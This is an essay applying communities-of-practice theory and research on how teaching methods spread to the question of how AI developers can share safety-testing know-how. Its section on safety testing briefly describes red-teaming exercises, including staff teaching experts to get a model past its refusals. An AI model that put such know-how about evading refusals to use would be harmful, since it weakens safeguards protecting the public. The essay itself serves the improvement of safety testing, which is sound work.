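# Communities of practice and the spread of safety-testing know-how between AI developers

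## What a community of practice is, and what safety testers do

A community of practice is a group of people who do the same kind of work, deal with each other regularly and develop shared ways of doing it. Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger introduced the term in their 1991 book *Situated Learning*, which argues that people learn a skill by taking part in the setting where others use it. Researchers have since applied the idea in education, health care and business, often to explain why one group fails to adopt a method that works well for another. Companies that train advanced AI models, called developers here, face a similar problem with their safety tests, the procedures for finding out whether a model can or will do harm.

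### Tacit knowledge and apprenticeship

Written instructions fall short partly because of tacit knowledge, which is what a skilled person can do but cannot fully put into words. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, named it, and summed it up in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) as "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can recognise a familiar face among thousands but cannot say how. *Personal Knowledge* (1958) gives the example of cyclists, who stay upright by steering towards the side they are tipping to. For a given lean, the curvature needed to restore balance is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and a beginner who memorised it would still fall off. Polanyi thought that apprentices learn such skills from a master's example, and pick up rules that the master is unaware of. Know-how, or practical skill in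 doing a task, includes both tacit knowledge and what people can write down.

Lave and Wenger were less interested in what knowledge an apprentice acquires than in the apprentice's role in the work. The overview *Jean Lave, Etienne Wenger and communities of practice* lists the groups whose studies they drew on, which were Yucatec midwives, Vai and Gola tailors, US Navy quartermasters, meat-cutters and members of Alcoholics Anonymous. Lave herself had studied the tailors in Liberia.

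An apprentice in one of those tailors' shops starts with the last steps of the job, sewing on buttons and hemming cuffs on garments that others have cut and assembled. Later he learns to sew the pieces together, and only after that to cut the cloth. He begins with hats and children's underwear and ends with the formal suit. The master does little that an observer would recognise as teaching, but the apprentice sees how trousers go together while he handles nearly finished pairs, and he learns why the cutter shaped the pieces as he did when he comes to sew them. This order also makes his early mistakes easier to fix, since he can unpick a crooked hem but a wrong cut spoils the cloth.

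Lave coined the term "legitimate peripheral participation" for this arrangement in her work on the tailors, as Wenger (1990) notes in his doctoral thesis, *Toward a theory of cultural transparency*. It means that a newcomer has an accepted part in real work, which starts with small tasks and grows. The boy hems clothes that are for sale, and the shop accepts that he belongs there. Wenger warns against treating the three words separately, and he points out that "peripheral" is ambiguous. Newcomers can enter a practice from its edge, but established members can also keep people at the edge to stop them from going further.

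### The claims office

Wenger did his own fieldwork in 1989 and 1990, in an office of about 200 people who processed health insurance claims for a large American insurer, which he calls Alinsu. He sat through two complete training classes, then took a desk in one of the units and processed claims himself. He used the office as the running example in his thesis and in his 1998 book, *Communities of Practice: Learning, Meaning, and Identity*. In *Situated Learning* (1991), he and Lave had taken the community of practice for granted and described learning as a path into it. The 1998 book, as he told Omidvar and Kislov (2014) in *The Evolution of the Communities of Practice Approach*, took learning for granted and described a community of practice as what results when people learn together.

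In a short article from the same year, *Communities of practice*, Wenger (1998) identified three defining features of such a community, and the claims office has all of them. The first is mutual engagement, which means that members deal with one another in the course of their work and form relationships as a result. Claims processors were formally assigned individual work, each with her own desk and quota, but they called questions over the partitions all day. Insurance plans, billing codes and laws kept changing, and nobody could remember everything, so the members of each unit relied on one another's knowledge.

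The second mark is joint enterprise, the members' shared understanding of what their work is about. Wenger (1999) observes in *Communities of practice and social learning systems* that an employer may set the number of claims to process in a day, but colleagues work out among themselves how to reach it. At Alinsu the point was to keep claims moving, and a good processor could find a legitimate way to get a charge reasonably reimbursed. When the computer refused a code on a claim Wenger was processing, an experienced colleague told him to try other codes until one worked, and treated this as a normal part of the job.

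The third mark is a shared repertoire, the stock of words, tools, routines and shortcuts that members have built up. Instructors taught trainees to fill in a cover form for every claim. On the job, processors waited for the batch number the computer issued at the end and filled in the form only if the number ended in Q, which meant the claim would go to quality review. Newcomers picked this up within weeks. Speaking privately about a different rule, one instructor told Wenger that as a trainer she could hardly tell the class that nobody followed it.

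During their eight-week class, trainees processed real claims, starting with ones the instructors thought they could handle. Quality reviewers checked every claim of theirs that led to a payment. After the class, trainees had low quotas, a period without telephone duty and an experienced colleague to answer questions. Many still found the move to the floor hard. Wenger suspected that the class might be too long, though most people in the office believed it was too short, because trainees lost the classmates they had learned to ask when it ended. They then had to find new people to ask while everyone around them was trying to meet a quota.

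### Documents, brokers and boundary objects

Wenger uses two terms to describe how a community keeps what it has learned. Participation means doing the work, talking about it and watching others do it. Reification, literally "making into a thing", covers the documents, tools and terms that the work produces. Wenger (2009), in a later essay also called *Communities of practice and social learning systems*, argues that learning needs both, because documents can't be understood on their own and talk without documents is soon forgotten. Both were present in an exchange at Alinsu, where a processor asked the room what a recent memo about chiropractors had been about. One colleague answered that chiropractors could no longer do colonics, and another added that the treatment was beyond the scope of their practice. The memo had recorded the rule, and her colleagues reminded her of it while she had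 a claim on her screen.

The pair matters for anyone who writes instructions. In his 1998 book, whose introduction is titled *A social theory of learning*, Wenger argues that a textbook or curriculum gives learners an extra task, because they have to make sense of the text as well as the practice it describes. Someone who knows only the text tends to have a brittle understanding, which fails in cases the text doesn't cover. Wenger writes in a later essay that even when a practitioner follows a procedure, "it is not the procedure that does the following".

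This kind of trouble is most likely where two communities meet, and Wenger describes two sorts of link between them. One is a boundary object, a document or tool that both communities use, though each may read it differently. The term comes from the sociologist Susan Leigh Star, who studied how professionals and amateurs worked together to collect museum specimens. Wenger's example is a worksheet that processors used to work out payments for retired customers who had Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, as their main cover and Alinsu as their second. Alinsu topped up Medicare's payments only enough to bring the customer's total for the year to what Alinsu alone would have paid. Processors did the sum line by line, with running totals on lines C, F and J.

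The results confused both customers and processors. Wenger gives the invented example of a customer who regularly claims $250 for drugs that Medicare does not cover and normally gets 80 per cent, or $200, from Alinsu. In June he has an operation for $5,000. Medicare pays $4,500, which is $500 more than Alinsu alone would have paid, and Alinsu deducts that $500 from his later payments. He receives nothing for his drug claims in July and September, which use up $400 of the deduction, and $100 in November. Processors could fill in the sheet correctly, but they could not explain to an angry customer on the telephone why he had received nothing. The company drafted a letter of explanation, which led to more calls, and then held a meeting at which an instructor explained the steps and their history but not their purpose. The office still called the procedure "the C, F, and J thing" afterwards.

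The people who designed the worksheet understood it, but they belonged to another community, several layers of administration away, and had built it so that processors could use it without understanding it. This was enough for a simple calculation but not for a conversation with a customer. Wenger thought Alinsu could have connected the two groups without a better form, by having people from both work through the same sheet together.

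The other link is a broker, a person who belongs to two communities and carries practice from one to the other. Wenger took the idea from the linguist Penny Eckert, who had noticed in a high school that new styles and ideas entered a group of friends more through members at its edge, who had ties elsewhere, than through its leaders. At Alinsu an assistant manager came close to the role. She had been a claims processor, and after visiting a client company she told a unit meeting about its employees' complaints about the telephone service. The processors listened and agreed, but it stayed unclear what they should do differently. Wenger writes that a broker needs enough standing for people to listen and enough distance to bring them something new. Brokers' work is easy to overlook because they often belong fully to neither side.

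### From a description to a management tool

The theory so far describes how people learn, whether or not anyone has planned it, but businesses wanted to put it to use. By the mid-1990s many had spent money on large databases meant to store what their employees knew, and the results had disappointed them. Wenger was by then speaking at management conferences, and managers were receptive to the idea that knowledge is held by groups of colleagues. He later told Omidvar and Kislov that managers were not content with a new way of seeing their organisation and asked what they should do.

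In his 1998 article, Wenger already advised companies to give people time for these groups, count participation in performance reviews, and pay for travel and meetings. He also warned that managers cannot design such a community from outside, and that some communities wither under official attention. *Cultivating Communities of Practice* (2002), which he wrote with Richard McDermott and William Snyder, made setting up and tending communities the main subject. Omidvar and Kislov call the older use of the term analytical and the newer one instrumental, and both are still current. A company that announces a "community of practice" may therefore have started only a mailing list and a monthly call, with none of the three marks yet in place.

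### What safety testers do

AI safety tests come in two main kinds. One is the evaluation, which has set tasks and a scoring rule. In cybersecurity, for instance, testers hide a string of characters on a computer with a known weakness, let the model run commands, and count the task as solved if the model retrieves the string. They do this for a range of tasks, often with several attempts at each, and report the share solved. Testers also try to get the model to perform as well as it can, which is called elicitation. The developer can then compare the score with a limit it set beforehand and decide whether the model needs further safeguards.

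In red teaming, people or programs search for harmful behaviour without a fixed list of tasks, choosing what to try next based on what they have found. The *Issue Brief* on red teaming from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI companies, describes several early exercises. When Microsoft first received GPT-4 from OpenAI in 2022, more than 20 Microsoft specialists in law, security, engineering and other fields tested the model on its own for as many kinds of failure as they could find. Once Microsoft had built the model into its Bing chatbot, more than 50 people tested that product in weekly rounds. Google DeepMind automated the search by having one language model write about 500,000 questions for another and using a scoring program to pick out the harmful replies.

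Anthropic's 2023 exercise is an example of how the two kinds of test connect. Over six months, its staff spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts to find out whether a model could help someone cause biological harm. The experts knew which steps towards a weapon are hard, and so which answers would matter. Anthropic's staff taught them how to get a model past its refusals. Their joint work led to evaluations that the company could run again on later models. Anthropic nonetheless described red teaming at the time as "more art than science".

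Both developers and outside evaluators do this work. Developers have their own testing teams, and they also hire contractors or recruit specialists for a single exercise, as OpenAI did with 41 outside experts for GPT-4. Outside evaluators include independent organisations, such as the non-profit METR, and government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. To test a model before its release, they generally need access from the developer.

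A test that one developer invents matters to the others because their models are similar. If one company's model gives real help with a pathogen, a rival's model of similar ability may well do so too, and a person who wants that help needs only one developer to have missed the danger. A rival that runs the test badly may be worse off than one that never ran it, because a misleadingly low score suggests that the model is safe. Developers also need to run a test in much the same way if they want to compare results.

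The practical question is how to get a safety test developed at one company carried out well at a rival, and whether the theory of communities of practice can help. Wenger allowed for communities that cross company lines, but the example in his 1998 article is of engineers at suppliers and buyers, who have good reason to talk. AI developers compete, and they keep much of what their testers know secret. The first step is to look at university teaching, where researchers have followed new methods from one instructor to the next and recorded which ones lasted, and to work out from that record what the theory predicts for testers at rival companies. The next step is to separate what testers can write down, which they can share through reports, datasets and software, from what they cannot, which they can pass on by working together. The remaining steps are to address the obstacles of secrecy and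 competition law, and then to check that the rival's testers have really taken up the practice.

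## What moved teaching methods from one instructor to another

University physicists have had well-tested alternatives to the lecture for about thirty years. In Peer Instruction, one of the best known, the instructor lectures briefly and then shows the class a conceptual question, usually multiple choice. Students answer it on their own with a clicker, talk it over in groups and answer again, and then the instructor discusses the answer. Other methods replace most of the lecture with group work. Education researchers call such methods research-based instructional strategies, and the general approach active learning, because students spend class time working on the material instead of listening. The methods have names, published materials and good evidence behind them, so a physicist can easily look one up, but many who have tried one have gone back to lecturing.

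### Trying a method and keeping it

Much of the research on this problem borrows from Everett Rogers, an American sociologist who studied how new practices spread. Rogers divided a person's adoption of a new practice into five stages. An instructor learns that the practice exists (knowledge), becomes convinced of its benefits (persuasion), chooses to use it (decision), puts it to use (implementation), and then continues or gives it up (confirmation). A good talk or article may get her through the first three stages. The last two take place in her own classroom, where she has to judge how long to let a discussion run and what to do when students won't talk. The apprentices Lave and Wenger studied learned skills of this kind on the job.

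Henderson, Dancy and Niewiadomska-Bugaj studied at which stage American physics instructors drop out of the process of adopting a teaching method. In autumn 2008 they surveyed 722 instructors, about half of those invited. Respondents read short descriptions of 24 teaching methods and said whether they had heard of each one, had used it in the past or used it now. Nearly nine in ten knew of at least one, and 72 per cent had tried one. But about a third of those who had tried a method no longer used any of the 24, the largest loss at any stage.

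Instructors who read teaching journals or attended talks and workshops were more likely to know about the methods or to use them. But the factors associated with hearing about a method differed a good deal from those associated with continuing to use it. Henderson and colleagues concluded that the usual publicity was good at getting instructors to try something new, but that they needed more help once they had started. Some common explanations for why instructors give up a method did not hold. Age, type of institution and the share of the job spent on teaching made no difference at any stage, and neither a busy research career nor a large class stopped instructors from using at least some of the methods.

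Dancy, Henderson and colleagues (2022), in *Physics instructors' knowledge and use of active learning has increased*, compared these answers with those of 1,176 instructors in 2019.

| Share of physics instructors who | 2008 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| knew of no research-based method | 12% | 2% |
| knew of at least one but had tried none | 16% | 8% |
| had tried at least one and now used none | 23% | 4% |
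| used at least one | 49% | 87% |

Among instructors who had tried at least one method, the share who no longer used any fell from 32 per cent in 2008 to about 5 per cent in 2019. Differences between the surveys probably account for some of this. The 2008 survey counted anyone who had used a method "in the past" as a former user, while the 2019 survey counted only those who had tried it "in this course" and stopped. An instructor who had given up Peer Instruction in another course would therefore have counted as a former user in 2008 but as someone who had never used it in 2019. The 2019 list had 14 methods, only eight of them from the earlier list, and included small-group work, so an instructor who had dropped every other method but still put students into groups counted as a continuing user. Only about one in five of the physics, chemistry and mathematics instructors invited in 2019 responded,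 and they may have been the more interested ones. The true rate of stopping in 2019 was probably above 5 per cent, though these differences are unlikely to explain the whole fall.

Help for new instructors had improved in the meantime. About 40 per cent of new physics faculty in the United States attend a national workshop on teaching, and from 2015 attendees could go on to join a small online group that met roughly every other week for a year to discuss problems in their classes. Physics departments had also come to expect more than lecturing. Dancy and colleagues mention both developments but do not claim to know how much either contributed.

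They were less pleased with the amount of active learning. An earlier meta-analysis had found that active learning narrows the gaps in exam scores and pass rates between groups of students when it takes up more than about two-thirds of class time. Fewer than 30 per cent of the 2019 respondents used it that much. The methods they used most fit inside a lecture, such as Peer Instruction, which 60 per cent used. Although 74 per cent knew of SCALE-UP or a similar studio format, only 26 per cent used one. In these formats, students sit in groups of three at shared tables and do short experiments and problems for most of the session. Most instructors had kept some active learning, but in a form that left the lecture largely unchanged.

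### A specialist in the classroom

The one-in-three figure from 2008 caught the attention of Carl Wieman, a Nobel laureate in physics who had founded a programme to improve science teaching at the University of British Columbia in Canada. *Use of research-based instructional strategies* (Wieman, Deslauriers and Gilley, 2013) reported that of 70 instructors who had adopted new methods with the programme's support, one had stopped using them.

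The programme gave departments grants, about $1.7 million over six years for a large one, and they spent most of the money on science education specialists. The specialists knew the subject well, typically with a doctorate in it, and the programme had trained them in teaching methods. A specialist usually worked with an instructor through two rounds of the same course, one to introduce the methods and one to refine them. Together they wrote clicker questions and worksheets. The specialist then sat in on many of the classes, interviewed students, sometimes helped run an activity, and gave the instructor feedback. After the second round, the instructor taught alone.

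The comparison with American physicists is less exact than the two figures make it look. Wieman and colleagues counted only people who had taught for at least a year without a specialist, which left out many of the roughly 100 others who had taken part. They also left out three instructors who resisted from the start and either refused or gave up within the term. Including them would raise the figure to four out of 73, or about 5 per cent. In most cases no more than three years had passed since the specialist left, whereas an American respondent might have tried a method early in a long career and had many years to drop it. Most of the information also came from the specialists themselves and was not independently checked.

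Even so, the programme did well, which has several possible explanations. Participating departments offered instructors extra assistants and time off from other teaching. Colleagues were using and discussing the same methods, and students began to expect them. Some large courses required all their instructors to use them. Deans and department heads monitored progress because the grant depended on it. Wieman and colleagues point out that this pressure also brought in reluctant instructors, who might have been expected to give up sooner but also continued. Of 50 instructors in physics and earth sciences who had the chance to use the methods in another course, 46 did so with little or no help, though most of these reports came from instructors who knew what the researchers hoped to hear.

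Wieman and colleagues offer their explanation as speculation, putting the specialist's help first and the supportive department second. The specialists had written down much of what they knew in guides on the programme's website, but the researchers considered such a guide "very different from having someone in the classroom" who can help at a critical moment. The 2019 survey is a reason to be careful about this conclusion. By then American instructors were reporting that they stopped using new methods at about the same rate as those in British Columbia, and probably few of them had had a specialist in the room. However, instructors in British Columbia had typically taken on several methods at once, which is harder to keep up than an occasional clicker question.

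Instructors in this programme had an expert coach and a group of colleagues doing the same thing, and many already wanted to change. The coach, the peer group and the selection of keen people are separate possible causes, and someone who wants to move a practice elsewhere needs to know which of them mattered. If it was the coach, sending an expert makes sense. If it was the group, an expert's visit will achieve little unless colleagues take up the practice together. If it was mainly keenness, neither will do much for people who aren't interested. Counting who stopped doesn't separate these causes, but an experiment that assigns the help at random can at least remove the effect of keenness.

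### Experiments with coaches and partners

The experiments were done in schools, where pupils' test scores provide a common measure of results. Papay, Taylor and colleagues describe theirs, run in a Tennessee district in 2013–14, in *Learning Job Skills from Colleagues at Work*. School leaders there observe every teacher several times a year and score 19 skills from 1 to 5, including asking questions and managing behaviour. The researchers wrote a program that paired each weaker teacher with a colleague in the same school who scored 4 or 5 on as many as possible of the skills on which the weaker teacher scored below 3. They ran it for all 14 schools that had volunteered, then sent the lists of pairs to the principals of seven schools chosen at random. Only the researchers knew the pairs for the other seven schools.

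The principals introduced the pairs and explained why they had been matched. A short guide suggested that they watch each other teach, go over each other's evaluations and lesson plans, and follow up on what they had agreed. The researchers know little about what the pairs did, and only 61 per cent of the weaker teachers took part as planned. At the end of the year, pupils of the weaker teachers in the chosen schools scored 0.12 standard deviations higher than pupils of comparable teachers in the other schools. That would move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 55th percentile, roughly the difference between a teacher from the bottom quarter and a typical one. Across all teachers the gain was about 0.06 standard deviations, and the stronger partners' own pupils did no worse.

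The study had only fourteen schools, which the researchers had matched in seven pairs before picking one from each. They could have picked them in 128 ways, so they calculated what the result would have been under each. For the weaker teachers, about 3 per cent of these arrangements gave an effect as large as the real one, so chance is an unlikely explanation. For all teachers together, the figure was 25 per cent, so the overall gain could easily be luck. The effect on weaker teachers seemed to last into the following year, but by then a third of the teachers had left the sample and the estimate was very uncertain.

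The gain depended on how well the partner's strengths matched the weaker teacher's gaps. It was 0.19 standard deviations when the partner was strong in more than about half of the skills the weaker teacher lacked, and 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero, when the match was poorer. The partner's overall quality, judged by past pupils' progress, made little difference. This suggests that teachers learned particular skills from colleagues who had them, even though those colleagues had no special training as coaches. If the scheme had worked by making weaker teachers feel watched or try harder, a poorly matched partner should have helped nearly as much.

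Teachers also seem to learn from one another without any scheme. Jackson and Bruegmann, in *Teaching Students and Teaching Each Other*, followed elementary school teachers over several years and found that a teacher's pupils learn more when she has more effective colleagues. The benefit is greatest for less experienced teachers, and it persists over time, which suggests that good colleagues do more than prompt her to work harder. This was not an experiment, but the researchers compared each teacher with herself in other years, so general differences in keenness between teachers cannot explain the result.

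There is far more evidence on formal coaching. Kraft, Blazar and Hogan (2018), in *The Effect of Teacher Coaching on Instruction and Achievement*, combined 60 studies, 56 of them experiments. They counted a programme as coaching if an expert worked with teachers one to one, in the teachers' own classrooms and on specific skills, at least every couple of weeks over an extended period. On average, coaching improved teaching by 0.49 standard deviations, as judged by observers who did not know which teachers had been coached, and raised pupils' test scores by 0.18 standard deviations. Studies that find no effect are less likely to be published, and correcting for this lowered the figures to 0.34 and 0.14. Most of the programmes taught reading to young children, so the numbers may not apply to university physics.

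Coaching programmes that added group training sessions had larger effects on both teaching and test scores. Those that gave teachers lesson materials also seemed to do better, though this is less certain. This fits Wenger's view that people need both documents and participation. More hours of coaching made no difference, and Kraft and colleagues suspect that the quality and focus of the help matter more than the amount. They found no clear difference between coaches who came to the classroom and coaches who discussed recorded lessons over the internet, but only 13 studies covered online coaching, so they could not rule out a moderate difference. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the averages because the programmes also differed in other ways.

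Trials of larger programmes also found only a fraction of the improvement that trials of smaller ones did. A small project can hire the few best coaches and work only with teachers who want them, which a whole district cannot do. *How well does teacher coaching work as a professional development model* quotes Kraft and colleagues, who suggest keeping coaching to "a small corps of expert coaches working with willing participants". If they are right, the supply of good coaches and the willingness of teachers both limit how far a practice can spread through coaching.

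### Keen people

Without an experiment, it is hard to separate a programme's effect from the willingness of the people who join it. Weston, Laursen and Archie's *Exploring the Adoption of Research-Based Instructional Strategies in Undergraduate Mathematics* compared 492 former participants in Project NExT, a programme that many American mathematicians join early in their careers, with 142 mathematicians who had not taken part but had studied at the same universities under the same doctoral advisers. The participants lectured less, by 0.88 standard deviations. The gap fell to 0.50 after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the groups, such as length of teaching career and type of institution. Nobody had measured how interested these people were in teaching before they joined, so prior interest may explain some of the remaining gap. Instructors also lectured less when their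 departments expected them to use other methods, and this expectation predicted their teaching slightly better than participation in Project NExT did.

The same difficulty affects studies of who talks to whom. *Social network analysis and educational change* (2024) maps conversations about teaching in one science department at a Norwegian university. Of its 72 teaching staff, 42 filled in a questionnaire about their contacts and their readiness to try new things. The most innovative 16 per cent, about seven people, had together talked about teaching with two-thirds of the other staff in the past six months, and they were also closely connected with one another. But the correlations between being innovative and being well connected were moderate, between 0.32 and 0.37, and the data came from a single point in time, so it is unclear whether talking about teaching makes people more innovative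 or innovative people are more inclined to talk about it. The answers were also self-reported, and nobody observed the respondents' teaching.

An algorithm sorted the department's staff into four clusters based only on their conversations about teaching, and for 38 of the 42 respondents the cluster matched their research group. People mostly talked about teaching with colleagues they already worked with on research. Only 18 per cent of the connections involved talking about teaching once a month or more. News of a new method could easily reach everyone in such a department, but very few people would hear enough about it to learn how to use it.

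*Characterizing adopters of named active learning methods in physics* (Bukola, Brewe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 instructors who used one of four well-known methods, most of them for at least five years. All 20 had some training in their method and some connection with education research, and 11 did such research themselves. Training and contact with experts might be necessary, but the study cannot establish that they kept these instructors using the methods. The researchers found their original pool of participants through their own contacts, a notice on a professional society's website and personal referrals, which would tend to turn up people with this background. They also interviewed nobody who had given up a method, so the study does not show how many former users had the same training and contacts.

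### Groups of colleagues

In 2012, the engineering college of the University of Illinois began a programme that its organisers based directly on Wenger's idea. Instructors could apply for money to redesign a large course if they formed a team of at least three. The organisers had seen earlier reforms collapse when the one enthusiast behind them moved to another course. Teams met every week, joined by a mentor from the programme's leadership, a colleague who had experience with new teaching methods. The organisers called the teams communities of practice, but not all of them became one. The organisers turned down three for further funding because the members had not come to work together or would not evaluate what they did, and two more chose not to reapply because they were not working well.

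West and Herman traced one method through the college in *Mapping the Spread of Collaborative Learning Methods in Gateway STEM Courses* (2015). Small teams of students work through a sheet of realistic problems in their weekly discussion section. Everyone hands in a sheet, but the teaching assistant marks only one from each team, picked at random, and gives the whole team that grade, which gives them a reason to make sure everyone understands. An engineering section of a calculus course had used this system for years. Matthew West came across it while co-teaching that section, and in spring 2013 he and a colleague brought it into their dynamics course. By autumn 2014 it had spread to ten courses. About a year later, Herman, Hahn and West counted 14 courses in five departments and 28 instructors, most of whom had not used it before (*Sustaining Innovation in Engineering Education through Faculty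 Communities*, 2016).

West and Herman noticed that the method almost always passed between instructors who had been in regular contact for at least a semester. Some had taught a course together. In computer science, West attended the weekly meetings as a mentor, and instructors there adopted the method in four courses. A materials scientist who had heard good things about the method sat in on the mechanics team's weekly meetings for a semester before using it in his own course, and a new team then formed in his department. West and Herman describe his semester with the team as legitimate peripheral participation.

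The mentors acted as brokers, meeting each week to compare notes and then going back to their separate teams. Herman and colleagues credit this arrangement with carrying the method between departments. Most teams had little other contact, and without a mentor some would have had no working link to the rest of the programme.

The groups also seem to have helped the new practices last. The college cut the programme's budget by nearly half in 2015, but the programme still supported 13 active projects that year, up from 12 in 2013, partly because several established teams had voluntarily given up their funding. Seven teams carried on after their funding ended. The electrical and computer engineering team broke up in 2014, but ordinary course-sharing was enough to keep its method in use, because its members' co-teachers kept using the worksheets and introduced them to the next people they taught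 with.

All this comes from people who ran the programme. There was no comparison group, and the evidence that instructors used the method as intended is largely a survey in which students said they liked it. Tomkin and colleagues, also at Illinois, had observers record what happened in large lectures and found that instructors who belonged to the teams spent more time on active learning than colleagues who did not. But the teams had applied to join, so their members may already have been more willing to change. Sean Gehrke and Adrianna Kezar's survey of more than 2,500 participants in four national communities for science teaching relates what members did in these communities to the changes they reported in their own departments. It has a similar limitation because it did not include people who had never joined.

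Help from someone who already has the skill is the best-supported of the three causes. It worked in the coaching trials and the Tennessee experiment, where researchers chose at random who received it, though in Tennessee it worked mainly where the helper's strengths matched the learner's needs. Keenness explains a good part of the difference between people who join programmes and people who don't, but it cannot explain the results of those experiments. The evidence for the peer group is weaker because none of these researchers assigned instructors to groups at random. The Illinois groups also had mentors, so nobody can say how the teams would have done without that mentoring.

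Groups may still spread a method further than a coach can. An expert can help only a few people at a time, and the coaching trials suggest that the quality of help suffers when a programme tries to reach everyone. In Illinois, people who had learned the worksheet method went on to teach it to others, and it stayed in use when instructors changed. A method that requires more of the instructor probably also needs more shared work. Most users of Peer Instruction whom Bukola and colleagues interviewed had taken formal training in it, and several had first heard of it that way. None of the four SCALE-UP users had formal training in that method, and one named this as a difficulty. They had taught with it as graduate assistants, watched others use it or learned from colleagues. Four people are too few to prove anything, but their experience is consistent with the national survey, in which the methods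 that spread furthest were those that changed the lecture least.

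## What the model predicts for safety testers at rival companies

In *Communities of Practice as a Social Theory of Learning* (Farnsworth, Kleanthous and Wenger-Trayner, 2016), an interview published under his current surname, Wenger describes a social theory as a tool for making sense of what people do. In his view, such a theory can't be true or false. Researchers judge it by its usefulness, and their research can lead them to drop it altogether. But a developer deciding whether to send a rival a report or a person needs to know what should happen if the theory is right, and what would show that it is wrong. Wenger made no predictions about safety testers, but at least five follow from his work and from that of two writers who extended it to competing companies.

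### 1. Publication spreads awareness faster than competence

The model predicts that when a developer publishes a safety test, testers at other companies will soon know about it, but many will run it badly until they have worked with someone who runs it well. The surveys of physics instructors found a similar gap between trying a method and keeping it. Brown and Duguid (2000) argue in *Knowledge and Organization* that such gaps arise because written knowledge is useful only to people who already share some of the practice behind it.

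A developer could test the prediction by giving a rival's team the written method and having both teams run it on the same model. The prediction would be false if teams new to the method regularly did as well as its inventors on their first attempt. The written method would have to be complete, because otherwise a poor result might only mean that the developer had left something out.

A well-known case at Xerox seems to count against the prediction. The anthropologist Julian Orr found that the company's photocopier technicians solved faults by telling each other stories, because the manual was often no help. Cox (2005), in *What are communities of practice?*, points out that Xerox later built a database called Eureka, in which technicians recorded a problem, its cause and the fix. It spread across the company and its users seemed satisfied, although it left out most of the storytelling. Brown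 and Duguid could reply that the technicians already did the same job, so a short tip was enough. That reply is fair, but it narrows the prediction, because it implies that documents may work well between two experienced testing teams and fail mainly with teams new to that kind of test.

### 2. Know-how passes more easily between similar teams than between departments

Brown and Duguid began with a contradiction in business research. Some researchers called knowledge "sticky" because companies struggled to move it between departments, while others called it "leaky" because it escaped to competitors. Sometimes the same knowledge does both, so it isn't enough to say, as was common, that tacit knowledge sticks and written knowledge leaks. For example, Xerox's researchers in Palo Alto developed a screen with windows and icons, but Xerox did little with it. Apple then used the idea in the Macintosh,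 and Microsoft later used it in Windows.

Brown and Duguid argue that know-how travels between people who do similar work. Researchers and production engineers at the same company do different jobs and interpret the same facts differently. Apple's researchers were doing much the same work as Xerox's. Brown and Duguid use the term "network of practice" for people who do similar work in different organisations. Most of these people never meet, but they can understand one another's reports and use one another's ideas.

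If this is right, biosecurity testers at a rival company should understand a new method for eliciting dangerous biological knowledge from a model more easily than product staff at the company that invented the method. It would count against the prediction if the product staff learned to use the method more readily than the rival's testers when both groups had the same documents and could ask the same questions. The comparison requires equal access because secrecy would otherwise give the inventor's own staff an advantage.

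The evidence for this prediction is thin. Brown and Duguid rely on a few famous cases, and they admit that the Xerox story is rather anecdotal. People remember it because the idea left the company, and nobody keeps count of the ideas that didn't. Some of Xerox's researchers also moved to Apple, so the story may show the value of hiring people more than the ease of sharing know-how at a distance.

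They also accept that new practices spread slowly even among specialists. The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed physicists building gravitational-wave detectors. One told him that copying someone else's detector exactly was very hard. The way a colleague glued on the sensors might be crucial, and the colleague might forget to mention that his technician always weighed them down with a copy of the journal *Physical Review*. Many safety tests are new enough to depend on details like this.

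### 3. Newcomers kept from the real work do not learn it

Lave and Wenger did not claim that every apprenticeship works. *Stories from "Situated Learning"*, artyom's web page of extracts from their book, lists four of the book's five cases as successes and the meat-cutters as a failure. The sociologist Hannah Meara Marshall observed the apprentice butchers in American supermarkets around 1970. The apprentices also attended a trade school, where they learned to make wholesale cuts that supermarkets no longer made and to sharpen knives, although an outside firm sharpened the stores' knives.

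In the store, a new apprentice usually learned to run the wrapping machine. If he did this well, the manager kept him there until another apprentice arrived, which could take years. Teaching him to cut meat would have cost money, because it would have taken an experienced butcher away from cutting. In some stores, the apprentice could not even see the butchers cut meat from where he stood. One apprentice was afraid to go into the back room, because everyone there knew so much about meat and he knew nothing.

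Lave and Wenger contrast this with US Navy quartermasters, who plot a ship's position. When the ship enters harbour, a novice takes depth readings or compass bearings as one of a team of six. He can follow what the others do with his numbers, and he moves through the other jobs as he learns. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, who studied the quartermasters, met two chiefs who preferred recruits without specialised schooling because they had no bad habits to unlearn.

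A visiting tester could easily end up like the apprentice meat-cutters at the wrapping machine. She might attend a rival's weekly meetings but never see the model's raw answers, or write prompts for weeks without hearing which ones worked. A guided tour would probably teach her even less. Brown and Duguid quote the head of Chaparral Steel, who was happy to show visitors almost everything in his plant because he thought they couldn't take it home. The prediction would be false if visitors with restricted access later ran the test as well as those who had participated fully. The meat-cutters' case illustrates the prediction but is weak evidence for it, since supermarkets and naval ships differ in many other ways, and nobody measured the skills of comparable apprentices with and without access.

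### 4. A few brokers do much of the carrying

At Illinois, a few mentors linked teaching teams that had little other contact. Brown and Duguid expect people who change jobs to link groups inside a company in a similar way, because they understand both the group they left and the one they joined. The people most likely to link AI developers are testers who move from one company to another and outside evaluators who work closely with several.

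The theory predicts that when a tester joins a rival and starts running a test she helped to design, her new colleagues will learn it by working with her and keep running it after she leaves. If the test works only while she runs it, the team has not learned it. Companies without such a broker should take longer to reach the same standard, even if they have the same documents. If they progress just as fast, that would count against the prediction. Faster progress with a broker would not prove the prediction, however, because companies that recruit testers from rivals may simply care more about testing.

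Brokers can also fail. Wenger notes that someone who returns from a conference with a new idea may have to work hard to persuade colleagues to adopt it. The colleagues may also see time spent with outsiders as time taken from the real work.

### 5. Standards drift apart without contact

Wenger argues that every community of practice develops its own standards for good work. Groups that don't work together should therefore come to judge similar work differently, even without intending to.

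Brown and Duguid saw this happen at Xerox. Its researchers developed a new way of printing images and offered it to the engineers. The engineers tested the main parts and compared the results with the limits they used for similar parts in existing printers. The new parts did badly. The two groups stopped trusting each other and almost gave up on the project before they realised that the old limits hardly applied to the new technology. Both groups had accepted the tests as a common measure, but they no longer agreed on what the results meant.

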